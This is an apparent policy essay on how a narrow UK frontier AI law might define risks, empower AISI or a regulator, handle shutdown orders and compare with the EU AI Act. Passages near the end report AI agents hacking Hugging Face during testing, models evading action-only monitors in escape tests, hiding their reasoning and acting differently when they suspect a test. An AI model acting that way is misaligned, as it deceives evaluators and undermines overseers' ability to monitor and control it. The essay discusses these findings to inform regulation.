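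A list can still leave out an important risk. Developers' own lists have changed quickly, as OpenAI's and Google's did over persuasion and manipulation in 2025. Subsection (2) allows for such changes, but with some delay. In an emergency a delay of months would be too long, so Parliament might let an addition to the list take effect at once and lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved it.

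### Four hard cases

The closed list and an open definition would give different answers on several problems that people already describe as threats to national security.

| Case | Closed list | Open definition |
|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | Outside | A minister could include them, most easily if a foreign state made them |
| An open-weight model useful to attackers | Inside only if the help could contribute to large-scale harm | Inside if a minister thinks so, perhaps because of where the developer is based |
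| Mass fraud | Outside, unless it disrupts an essential service such as payments | Arguable, because the total losses are large |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | Outside | Probably inside |

**Election deepfakes** can do damage. In November 2023 a fake recording of the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, appeared to show him dismissing the importance of Armistice Day. Khan said it nearly caused serious disorder, but the police found that it broke no law. Cloning a voice doesn't require a frontier model, so duties on frontier developers would do little to prevent similar fakes. An open definition of national security risk would also let a minister decide which political material qualified, possibly weeks before an election. The National Security Act 2023 already makes foreign interference a crime, which is a better tool for the worst cases.

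Concern about online content also tends to widen in scope. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats*, the extremism expert Farah Pandith supports MI5's new AI centre but says that McCallum underplayed how social media algorithms radicalise young people. She may well be right, but a frontier AI law that covered everything that contributes to extremism would soon regulate teenagers' social media feeds.

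**Open-weight models** are harder to classify because the lack of restrictions that worries British officials can also make them useful to defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company first tried to defend itself with a model from a leading American developer, but that model's guardrails against cyber misuse hindered the work. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face turned instead to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu AI.

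Under the closed list, a developer would have to judge whether releasing such a model could contribute to large-scale harm. The model's usefulness to defenders would be relevant to whether the overall risk had risen. Under an open definition, a minister could object to the model simply because it was Chinese. There may be sound reasons to keep Chinese models out of government departments, but they have little to do with what the models can help an attacker do.

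Banks, phone companies and the police are better placed to deal with **mass fraud**, though the case for including it is stronger than it first appears. Narayan began his October list of AI risks with deepfakes that cheat people out of their money, and AISI's remit has included fraud since 2025. Criminals stole £1.17 billion through payment fraud in 2024, according to the trade body UK Finance, but they did so in millions of separate thefts, most of which need no AI. Developers also could not write a safety case showing that a model could never help a fraudster, since fraudsters mostly need fluent emails.

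**Dependence on foreign suppliers** is a security problem. In the Lords debate in January, one speaker pointed to a £240 million defence contract with the American company Palantir and warned that Britain was coming to rely on systems it could not inspect or stop using. The White House's request in September that developers keep new models from AISI is a stronger example of the problem. Woollacott quotes Narayan calling frontier AI a question of "democratic power" as well as of national security. But a developer cannot test its model for Britain's overdependence on it, or fix that with a safeguard. Ministers would have to address it through what the government buys and builds.

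### From "safety" to "security"

The argument about the scope of a law partly continues one about AISI's name. When the government replaced "safety" with "security" in the name in February 2025, it said the change would "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications", as the House of Lords Library records. Three days earlier, Britain had declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which was mostly about inclusion and sustainability, partly because ministers thought it did not cover national security enough.

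Supporters of the change have a practical case. AISI's technical staff cannot study every way AI might hurt someone, so they now concentrate on risks where government can contribute secret intelligence on weapons and hostile states. A security focus also appeals to politicians who distrust regulation. "Safety" had become an awkward word in Washington by 2025, and that June the Trump administration dropped it from the name of the US testing institute. A minister who wants to pass a frontier AI law will win votes more easily by talking about bioweapons than about bias.

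At the time, the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the new remit explicitly left out bias. According to a speaker in the January debate, the Institution of Engineering and Technology has since argued that assessments of AI risk should cover not only physical harm but also financial harm, social harm and harm to mental health. These other harms are already happening and are more certain than a biological attack. In 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions found that a system for spotting fraudulent benefit claims singled out people of some ages and nationalities more than others.

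But that system was not a frontier model. Most everyday harm comes from how organisations use fairly ordinary software, and a law on a handful of frontier developers would not address it even if the law covered bias at length. The critics' better argument is the political one that a government might pass a narrow law and then claim to have dealt with AI. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told MPs in December 2025 that she was considering "specific areas where we may need to act" rather than an all-encompassing bill. That approach is reasonable only if ministers eventually act on the other areas too.

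Some safety researchers feared that the word "security" would direct attention to terrorists and spies and away from accidents. AISI's work suggests that this has not happened. It kept one team working on how to control AI systems that might try to undermine their overseers, and another on aligning models with human intentions. But accidents are still the risk most easily left out of a law written in terms of security, so the law's list of risks needs to include loss of control separately.

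The worry about secrecy is harder to answer, because closer work with MI5 will give AISI more results that it cannot publish. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a detailed report on how a model could help to make a pathogen would itself be dangerous. An Act could at least make publication the default. Officials who withheld an assessment of a frontier model would have to give a general reason in public and show the full text to the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers who can see secret material.

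## Who would enforce the law, and with what powers?

A small independent regulator would be the best enforcer of a narrow law on frontier AI, with AISI testing models under a legal right of access. Britain has no such regulator, and ministers have not proposed one. A committee of MPs has produced the fullest public list of what an enforcer would need.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, the first report of a long inquiry, on 18 November 2026. The inquiry had opened five weeks earlier with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. The MPs then put that evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

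### The ten gaps

The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and recommended action on each. The last column below adds what each remedy would need in practice.

| Gap | What the committee wants | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Harms and risk thresholds | Government, accountable to Parliament, defines the harms and decides which risks are acceptable | A political decision that no regulator can make alone |
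| Access to models | Statutory powers | Testers, secure facilities and deadlines |
| Companies' safety claims | Independent verification | Reviewers whom the company did not choose |
| Internal use and training | Controls, with containment that someone can enforce | Inspectors who can search a company's internal records |
| Proof of safety | Evidence before release | Staff who can find the weak step in a safety case |
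| Incidents | Compulsory reporting | People who can act on a report the same day |
| Dangerous deployment | A power to stop it | An emergency procedure and a fast appeal |
| Irreversible release | Stronger safeguards | A decision before anyone can download the weights |
| Liability and redress | Better ways to hold companies liable and compensate people | Courts more than a regulator |
| Whistleblowers | Stronger protection | A confidential channel to someone with powers |

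Several gaps can't be usefully filled until others are. A regulator could hardly use a power to stop a release without the right to see the model, and it could not verify a claim of acceptable risk until someone had decided what was acceptable. Access and incident reporting should therefore come early, because officials need both before they can use the other powers.

The committee thinks more than one law would be needed. It suggests five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention. A frontier regulator would mainly enforce the targeted rules and the duty to prevent harm. That duty would cover dangers nobody had thought to list, but a breach would be harder to prove than a missed reporting deadline.

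The government has not yet formally replied. Departments normally have two months, so a reply would be due in mid-January 2027. In September, before the report came out, Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

The closest thing to a response came on 30 November, when Byrne questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in Parliament. Burnham set out four principles, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Humans must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage risk. AI must serve the public good.

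Byrne said these principles echoed the committee's report, and they do on incidents and verification. But Burnham presented them as the start of an international conversation and did not promise any British powers to enforce them. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles, given that Anthropic had just redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that some in the industry had told him intervention was needed, but he did not say which principles they would accept.

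### Three possible enforcers

| | AISI with statutory powers | New regulator, advised by AISI | Ofcom, advised by AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | Strong | Borrowed from AISI at first | Borrowed from AISI |
| Experience of enforcement | None | None, though it could recruit some | Strong |
| Independence from ministers | Weak while AISI is in the Cabinet Office | Strong, if the Act protects it | Strong |
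| Time to start | Short | Probably years | Short |
| Main danger | Companies and staff become less open | Too small to stand up to the companies | Frontier AI gets little attention among Ofcom's other work |

AISI is the obvious candidate, since it already tests the models, but its place in government is a serious problem. It now sits in the Cabinet Office, despite Kyle's promise in 2024 to make it more independent of ministers. If AISI had to decide whether to stop an American company's release during trade talks with Washington, few people would believe it had decided on the evidence alone. AISI also runs frontier agents itself and has reported an incident with one, so it could end up investigating its own staff.

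Unlike AISI, Ofcom has lawyers, investigators, powers to demand information and experience of fining foreign companies. Ministers have already chosen to extend its work to data centres. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill originally made Ofcom and DSIT joint regulators of these sites, but Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) records that the government moved amendments in February to make Ofcom the sole regulator. Medium and large commercial data centres will have to report to it, as will very large ones that companies run for their own use. Ofcom would therefore know which buildings British-hosted models run in, but it has no comparable knowledge of the models themselves.

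Others want a new body. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). That is a much bigger job than supervising a dozen or so frontier developers, and a body that also had to cover recruitment software and police cameras from the start might take years to address the risk of biological weapons.

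To avoid the delay, a frontier AI regulator could start as a separate unit within Ofcom, with its own head and budget, and become independent on a date set in the Act. The Office for Nuclear Regulation began similarly in 2011 as an agency of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, and became an independent body three years later. Developers could fund the AI regulator through a levy, as telecoms companies and banks do for their regulators, and it should be free to pay staff more than ordinary civil service salaries.

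### Would AISI lose the companies' trust?

The usual objection to giving AISI legal powers is that developers would stop confiding in it and its researchers would leave. The committee says that voluntary cooperation and access to talent have made AISI's work possible, and that both need protecting.

The objection is partly right about the companies. At present a developer's engineer can tell AISI about a flaw that nobody fully understands, because AISI cannot fine anyone. If AISI could open an enforcement case, the company's lawyers would want to read the engineer's email before it was sent. A legal power to demand documents would not make people volunteer their doubts.

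But trust did not guarantee access to models in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to submit one at Washington's request. Most of the large developers signed the EU's code of practice knowing that the Commission would be able to fine them. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence twice and still got deeper access in November, although it can only embarrass a company. This suggests that companies would keep dealing with AISI if it could impose fines, but it doesn't show that informal conversations would survive.

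There is less evidence about how AISI's staff would react to an enforcement role. Many of its researchers could earn more at the companies they test, and presumably stay for the research and the access. Enforcement would bring evidence rules, court appearances and limits on moving to a developer afterwards. AISI staff have written that they are not seeking to mandate requirements, but this describes their current role and doesn't mean they would resign if it changed.

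Separating investigation from enforcement, as UK aviation does, could avoid much of the problem. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can enter premises, take wreckage and require people to answer questions, but it investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign blame. The Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines and enforces the rules. AISI could likewise have a legal right to examine models but no power to punish developers. It would need to pass some findings to the regulator, such as evidence that a model had crossed a legal threshold. This would make developers a little more guarded, but otherwise the regulator might never hear about the most dangerous models.

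### Seeing a model and checking the company's claims

A right of access has to specify which versions of the model the testers get. They need one without safeguards, to find out what the model can do, and the one customers will use, to see whether they can break its safeguards. They also need enough computing power and a company engineer who will answer questions.

AISI has enough technical staff to do the testing. If ten developers each submitted five new models or major upgrades a year, and testing each one took six people four weeks, the total would be 50 × 6 × 4 = 1,200 weeks of work, or about 27 full-time testers working 44 weeks a year. But those testers would have little time for the research that makes their tests effective.

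The Act should set a deadline for testing, perhaps 30 days from the day the testers have a working model, and say what happens if they miss it. In ordinary cases it would be better to let the developer release the model at that point, because otherwise an understaffed regulator could hold up every release in the country. This is provided that the deadline is paused while a company is withholding something from the testers, and that the regulator can ask a tribunal for more time.

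Most tests do not require a model's weights. When a test does, such as retraining a model to see what abilities emerge, officials should work in the developer's own secure facility or on an isolated machine, and keep no copy. A government building that held the weights of every frontier model would be one of the world's best targets for spies. A developer should also be able to challenge a demand for weights before complying, because an appeal afterwards could not undo a leak.

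Checking a company's broader claims requires a different kind of access, to its records and staff. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, financial regulators can require a bank to commission a report from an independent expert, or appoint the expert themselves, and the bank pays either way. A frontier AI regulator that appointed the reviewers could avoid some of the problems with METR's arrangement, in which the company decides whom to admit and what to redact. The regulator would get the full report, and the company would have to persuade it that each redaction in the public version was necessary.

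### Incidents and internal use

Incident reports are of little use if they go to the wrong office, and the cyber security bill does not send them to AISI. According to the transcript, an amendment that MPs debated on 16 June would have required the government's cyber incident team to send AISI the technical details within 72 hours whenever an incident materially involved a machine-learning system. That would be an easy improvement, and ministers could probably arrange most of it without a law.

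Developers need a single place to report incidents, staffed at weekends. The number of reports could rise quickly. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may reflect better detection, but staff have to read the reports either way. The law should also guarantee that an honest report will not by itself lead to a fine. Otherwise, companies will have a reason not to investigate what happened.

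A regulator would find it hardest to see what developers do with a model before release. The committee wants controls on internal use and training, and "enforceable containment", meaning rules that keep a model inside the systems where its developer intends it to run. These controls have become more urgent because developers now use AI to build their next models. In a letter that Burnham read to MPs, AISI said there was evidence that this use of AI was speeding up development. It believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. A regulator that first saw a model shortly before release would have had no oversight during the months when the developer was already using it to write code for the next model.

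Inspectors would need to know when a developer starts internal use of a model above a set threshold, what permissions the model has and who monitors it. They could not read all the records. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its incidents in 2026, and such files contain customers' private data and the company's research. It would be more practical for inspectors to write the searches, run them on the developer's computers and examine a sample of the results. They should also be able to order specific changes, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed its monitoring.

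### Orders, penalties and appeals

British workplace safety law already has a model for stopping dangerous activity. An inspector who finds a machine that could seriously injure someone can issue a prohibition notice, which can take effect immediately. The employer can appeal to a tribunal, but the notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal suspends it. For less urgent problems, the inspector can issue an improvement notice with a deadline, and an appeal suspends the notice until it is decided.

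A frontier regulator could use the same two steps. It might give a developer three weeks to fix a weak filter, but halt a release immediately only if it had reasonable grounds to think the model crossed a legal threshold. An emergency order could last 14 days, with a hearing in the first seven before a tribunal that included technical experts. The regulator would have to persuade the tribunal to extend the order beyond 14 days. The developer's engineers should be able to give evidence throughout, for the same reasons that secret hearings are unsuitable for technical disputes.

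Stopping a new release mostly harms the developer, but withdrawing a model that hospitals and power companies already use can also harm people who rely on their services. The regulator should therefore consider narrower restrictions before a withdrawal. It could order the developer to block certain biology questions, limit the model to verified customers or turn off its ability to act on other computers.

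Fines need to be a share of worldwide turnover to matter to these companies. The penalty for hiding a bad test result should be much higher than the penalty for an honest misjudgement, because otherwise a developer does better by not testing. The Online Safety Act goes beyond fines and makes senior managers liable to prosecution if their company fails to comply with an information request. That would suit a frontier AI law, because the regulator would depend heavily on what companies told it.

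Fines do not compensate anyone, so the committee treats liability as a separate gap. At present, someone harmed by a model would normally have to prove that the developer was negligent, without being able to see its records. Parliament could let people sue for a breach of the new duties and use the regulator's findings as evidence, but developers would then fight every adverse finding harder.

### Whistleblowers

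Several of these powers depend on someone inside the company telling the enforcer where to look. British law protects workers who report a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety. Breaking a voluntary safety framework does not breach a legal obligation, so an engineer who revealed that a company had skipped a promised test would have to argue that skipping it endangered people. Making the promises legally binding would strengthen the engineer's position without changing employment law.

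Workers get the clearest legal protection when they report to an official body that the law names for the subject of their report, so Parliament should name the frontier regulator. The protection should cover contractors, who do much of the testing. It should also cover reports of serious risk where nobody has broken a rule, since the rules will often lag behind the technology.

Most frontier developers' staff work in California, where British employment law seldom applies. California's whistleblower protections were designed for reports to American authorities and might not help an employee who reported to a British regulator. The regulator could still offer a secure channel and keep the employee's name secret, but it could not promise to protect their job.

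### The emergency shutdown amendments

In 2026, MPs and peers tried to give ministers a much blunter power. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would have allowed regulations under which a minister could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, proposed it during the Commons stages of the cyber security bill, with eleven supporters from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru and one independent.

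The threshold for a minister to act was high. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of relevant computer systems, and that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk". That meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

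The regulations would have required data centres to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Failing to meet these requirements would have been a crime, and officials could have closed premises or turned systems off themselves.

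Within seven days of an order, the minister would have had to explain it to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House. If officials had stepped in to enforce the rules, the operator could have gone to the High Court, which could have cancelled or changed the requirements and awarded compensation. The amendment gave operators that right only against enforcement action, not against the shutdown order itself. An operator that simply obeyed would have had to rely on judicial review, in which a court decides whether a decision was lawful but not usually whether it was wise.

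The definitions also left out some of the most likely emergencies. They covered an AI system only if a substantial number of people in the UK, or the providers of essential services, could use it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July were being tested, so a far worse attack by similar agents might not have qualified. A model that gave someone instructions for making a pathogen would not have qualified either, because it would not have compromised a computer system.

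The Bill left the Commons without the clause. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the idea in the Lords. By 3 September, peers were calling for a "vital safety net", according to *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

The government rejected the call for a kill switch on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is much more worried about AI than the government is, agreed that switching off access "will do little to protect you" from superintelligent systems built in America (*UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, Slashdot,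 2026, reproducing the BBC's report).

### What a shutdown order could achieve

The government's reason is correct for some emergencies and beside the point in others.

| Situation | What a British order could do |
|---|---|
| The model runs in a British data centre | Stop it there, though other copies may be running abroad |
| The model runs abroad and causes trouble inside a British company | Make the company disconnect it |
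| The model runs abroad and someone there uses it to attack Britain | Very little; the attacker doesn't need British access |
| People have already downloaded the model | Stop known British organisations from using it, but not private users |
| An agent has copied itself to other computers | Remove the copies that investigators can find in Britain |

If the model behind the agent in the earlier electricity network example were changing settings at six network companies, an order to disconnect it would end the immediate danger, even if its servers were in Virginia and people in other countries could still use it. But the order would have to go to the network companies, and Sobel's amendment was directed at data centres.

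Switching off a whole data centre to stop one AI agent would be crude, even if the model were running there. Most data centres serve many customers, so a shutdown could also take down a bank or a hospital's records. In UK Parliament's transcript, Sobel quotes the government's own view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation". The power to turn off a single AI system was therefore the more useful half of the proposal.

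On 24 August, less than three weeks before they rejected the shutdown power, ministers proposed adding a similar power to the same Bill. It would let them order companies in critical sectors, including energy, water, transport, health and data centres, to stop buying from a supplier on national security grounds, or to restrict, disable or remove its products. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that the government adapted the power from the one it used against Huawei, but would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order.

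On its face, that power could cover an AI developer. A minister might use it to make every electricity company disconnect a dangerous model, which is most of what a British shutdown order could achieve. Its safeguards are weaker than those in Sobel's proposal in one important way, because a developer might not be told why its customers had left. It also does nothing about a model's ordinary users. A frontier law should include both kinds of order, with notice to the developer, a report to Parliament and a right of appeal.

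Neither would give Britain control of the model. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the objection that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. That dependence makes a shutdown harder to order, because essential services may have no alternative to switch to. It also means that others can cut off Britain's access. Chi Onwurah reminded MPs in June that the US government had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

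### Can a test result support a legal decision?

Any power to stop a dangerous model depends on officials being able to tell that it is dangerous, which is getting harder. AISI reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve difficult problems without the written reasoning that testers have relied on to see what a model is trying to do. The models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

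Models also often suspect that they are being tested. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96% of cases in one of AISI's alignment tests. It may have behaved better as a result, though the figure does not prove this. A regulator who wanted to rely on the model's good behaviour would have to rule out that effect, and a developer's lawyer who wanted to dismiss bad behaviour would have to show that the suspicion caused it.

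A test result showing that a model has a dangerous capability is much stronger evidence than one suggesting that it doesn't. If a model produces a working attack on a secure system, it can do so, whether or not it detected the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have performed less well than it could, or the testers may have used poor prompts.

Testing would leave considerable doubt even if the model were honest. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without breaking its limits. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* independent trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, which here is 0.3%. If customers give the agent ten million tasks a day, that could mean up to 30,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the agent behaves the same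 way in both. AISI's findings cast doubt on the second assumption.

The law can allow for this by requiring different levels of evidence for different decisions. Reasonable grounds, such as one repeatable demonstration of a dangerous ability, should be enough for a 14-day pause. A large fine should require proof that the developer more likely than not broke its duty. The best evidence for that will usually be what the company knew and did, which tests of the model cannot show. No test result should count as a certificate that a model is safe. AISI already declines to give one, and a developer that held one would use it to defend itself in court after an accident.

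The law also has to assign the burden of proof when a model's safety remains in doubt. If a regulator must prove that a model is dangerous, release becomes more likely as monitoring gets harder, because the regulator will more often lack proof. The draft clause on stopping puts the burden on the developer. Developers can fairly object that no test could fully satisfy the clause's "reasonable grounds" standard for a very capable model, and a cautious regulator might then block everything. The tribunal would have to judge whether the developer had used the best methods available and taken precautions that did not depend on the model's good behaviour, such as limited permissions and human approval for risky actions.

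As tests become less informative, the regulator will need to rely more on other evidence, including internal logs, incident reports and whistleblowers. A law that gave AISI nothing beyond a month's access to models before release would leave it relying on test results, the kind of evidence that is losing value fastest.

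## How does such a law differ from comprehensive AI regulation?

A narrow frontier law would regulate perhaps a dozen companies because of a few severe risks. Comprehensive AI regulation covers thousands or hundreds of thousands of organisations and also deals with everyday harms such as discrimination. Britain could have both, and many of the people who want one also want the other. The main disagreement is about which should come first, and whether a government that had passed a narrow law would ever pass a broad one.

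### How Britain regulates AI now

Regulators currently apply their own sectors' laws to the use of AI. At least 13 have some responsibility for AI and none specialises in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

This approach took shape when frontier AI barely existed. Ritchie and colleagues recount that in 2018 a House of Lords committee judged existing rules sufficient and thought the real risks of AI "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. The government admitted in its 2021 AI strategy that separate regulators might contradict each other or impose overlapping duties. It kept the approach, and in 2022 proposed common principles for regulators without putting them into law.

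Baroness Lloyd of Effra defended the policy for the government in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026). She said that sector regulators understand the risks, consumers and competition in their own markets, so "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use". In January, the government had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI.

Relying on sector regulators is reasonable for a medical scanner or a credit check. It works less well where a sector has no regulator, as the Tony Blair Institute said of educational technology, or where the regulator lacks money. In 2024, according to the same paper, the government had set aside £10 million to build up existing regulators' AI skills, compared with £400 million for AISI up to the end of the decade.

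The approach also leaves regulators unable to test AI systems before release or prevent their release, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out.

A narrow frontier law would fill part of that gap and leave existing regulators' roles unchanged. The Financial Conduct Authority would still supervise a bank's use of AI, and the Information Commissioner would still enforce data protection law. Even Lloyd's word "most" allows for such a law. The law might also help existing regulators, since the Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to share what it learns about models with them. A health regulator could then learn about a model's weaknesses before hospitals relied on it.

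### The EU's tiers

The EU AI Act starts from what people use an AI system for, and imposes heavier duties on uses that could do more harm. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, changed several of the Act's dates.

| Tier | Examples | What the law requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; reading workers' emotions; "nudification" apps | Nobody may sell or use them | Mostly since 2 February 2025; the nudification ban since 2 December 2026 |
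| High-risk uses | Recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking, policing | Risk management, checks on data, records, human oversight | 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026 |
| High-risk products | AI safety components in lifts or medical devices | Much the same, combined with product safety rules | 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027 |
| Limited risk | Chatbots and deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Mostly since 2 August 2026 |

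The Act creates no new duties for most other systems, such as spam filters. Its rules for general-purpose models are separate from these tiers and apply whatever people use the model for. A narrow British law would resemble that one part of the Act.

In the high-risk tier, the Act places duties on both the company that puts a system on the market (the "provider") and the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). A provider has to assess its system against the legal requirements before selling it, though for most listed uses, including recruitment, it can do this without an outside inspector. National authorities then police the market and can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the high-risk rules, and up to 7% for a prohibited use.

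### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a British alternative, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, in November 2023. It passed the Lords in May 2024 but fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election. He introduced it again in 2025, and it lapsed when that session ended in 2026.

The Bill would create an AI Authority above the existing regulators. The Authority would look for gaps between their responsibilities, align their approaches, review existing laws, monitor risks across the economy and accredit independent auditors. It would have to consider principles such as fairness, transparency and redress.

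Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would also have to designate an AI officer responsible for keeping its use of AI safe and unbiased, and let accredited auditors examine its systems. Anyone involved in training AI would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data they had used, and assure it that they had informed consent to use that data.

In *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, Holmes argues that the present approach fails people already affected by AI, including benefit claimants, job seekers, scam victims and transplant patients. He says they often have no clear way to get an explanation or challenge a decision.

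The Bill identifies that problem but doesn't solve it as well. Ministers would have to write most of the duties in regulations, and could also dissolve the Authority by regulation after a consultation. The phrase "any person involved in training AI" would seem to include a student doing coursework. Britain has about 1.4 million businesses with employees, so if a quarter of them used AI, 350,000 would need an AI officer. Many could give the title to someone who already handles data protection, but then the duty might not change much.

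| | UK approach today | Narrow frontier law | EU AI Act | Holmes's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Mainly organisations that use AI | A dozen or so developers | Developers, suppliers and users | Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI |
| At what point | Use | Training, internal use and release | Before sale and during use | Training data, then use |
| For which harms | Those each sector's law covers | Weapons, cyber attack, loss of control, theft of models | Harm to health, safety and basic rights, plus severe risks from advanced models | Mainly bias, secrecy and misuse of data |
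| Who enforces | At least 13 regulators | One small regulator, with AISI as tester | National authorities, and the Commission for general-purpose models | Existing regulators, coordinated by the AI Authority |
| Cost | Low, but uneven | High for each developer, nothing for most firms | Moderate for each high-risk system, across many firms | Small for each business, across a very large number |
| Rights for individuals | Those in equality, data protection and consumer law | None, unless Parliament lets people sue | To complain, and to get an explanation of some decisions | Warnings and a choice about consent for customers |

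The European Commission estimated in 2021 that complying with the high-risk rules would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average system priced at about €170,000, and that checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs come to between 5% and 9% of the price. The estimate predates the final text. The costs would be a greater burden for a small supplier with few customers than for a large one.

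### A hiring tool under each set of rules

Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment tool on an American developer's frontier model. A supermarket chain uses it to sort 40,000 applications, half of them from women. The tool marks people down for gaps in their employment, and it shortlists 3,000 of the men (15%) and 2,000 of the women (10%). The underlying model can also help an attacker who gets round the model's safeguards to break into a hospital's computer network.

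Under current British law, a woman whom the tool rejected could bring a claim against the supermarket for indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. The supermarket would have to show that penalising gaps was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, which would be difficult. But she would first have to suspect that something was wrong, and she has seen only a rejection email. Holmes told the Lords that young people are missing out on shortlists "without even knowing that it is AI" that rejected them. Data protection law entitles her to ask for human review if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, but that also depends on her finding out. In the hospital case, the attacker would be committing a crime, but the developer has no duty to test whether its model could help with such an attack.

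**A narrow frontier law** would require the developer to test the model's hacking ability, put safeguards in place, and hold the model back if the safeguards were inadequate. It would not help the woman, because the software firm and the supermarket would have no new duties and the developer would not have to assess the risk of discrimination.

The EU AI Act covers both problems. The developer already has duties on cyber attack. From December 2027, the software firm will have to examine its data for bias and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. The supermarket will have to tell candidates that it is using the tool and assign someone competent to oversee it. A rejected candidate will be able to ask how the tool contributed to the decision. Until then, she would have to rely on older European laws on discrimination and data protection, much as she would in Britain.

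Holmes's Bill would require all three companies to have an AI officer with a duty to prevent biased use, and an auditor might notice the difference between 15% and 10%. But the Bill's warnings and consent rules protect "customers", and the applicant isn't one; the software firm's customer is the supermarket. She would probably end up in the same employment tribunal, with somewhat better evidence if an audit had taken place. The AI Authority would monitor the hacking risk as one of many risks across the economy, but the Bill sets no thresholds and creates no duty to hold back a dangerous model.

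The Joint Committee on Human Rights would go further than either. It wants a regulator to approve some high-risk systems before anyone uses them, whereas the EU mostly lets suppliers of such tools assess themselves. It also wants duties to fall on whoever in the supply chain can best prevent the harm. Here that might be the software firm, which chose to penalise gaps, rather than the developer, whose model followed instructions.

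### The case for starting narrow

The best argument for a narrow law is that it can take effect sooner, and the EU's experience supports this. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act's rules on AI in recruitment will apply from December 2027 if the current dates hold. Its duties for general-purpose models, which fall on a few companies, have applied since August 2025, more than two years earlier, even though legislators added them to the proposal only after ChatGPT appeared.

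A narrow law also avoids some of the objections to a broad one. In the June debate, the Conservative peer Lord Young of Acton argued that red tape favours established companies that can afford compliance departments and penalises "scrappy upstarts". That is a fair criticism of Holmes's 350,000 AI officers, but a law covering only the largest developers would exempt nearly all upstarts. Young also said that Anthropic's decision to send its Mythos model to AISI showed that companies had a commercial incentive to be safe. Three months later Anthropic declined to submit a model because Washington had asked it not to, so the incentive is evidently not enough.

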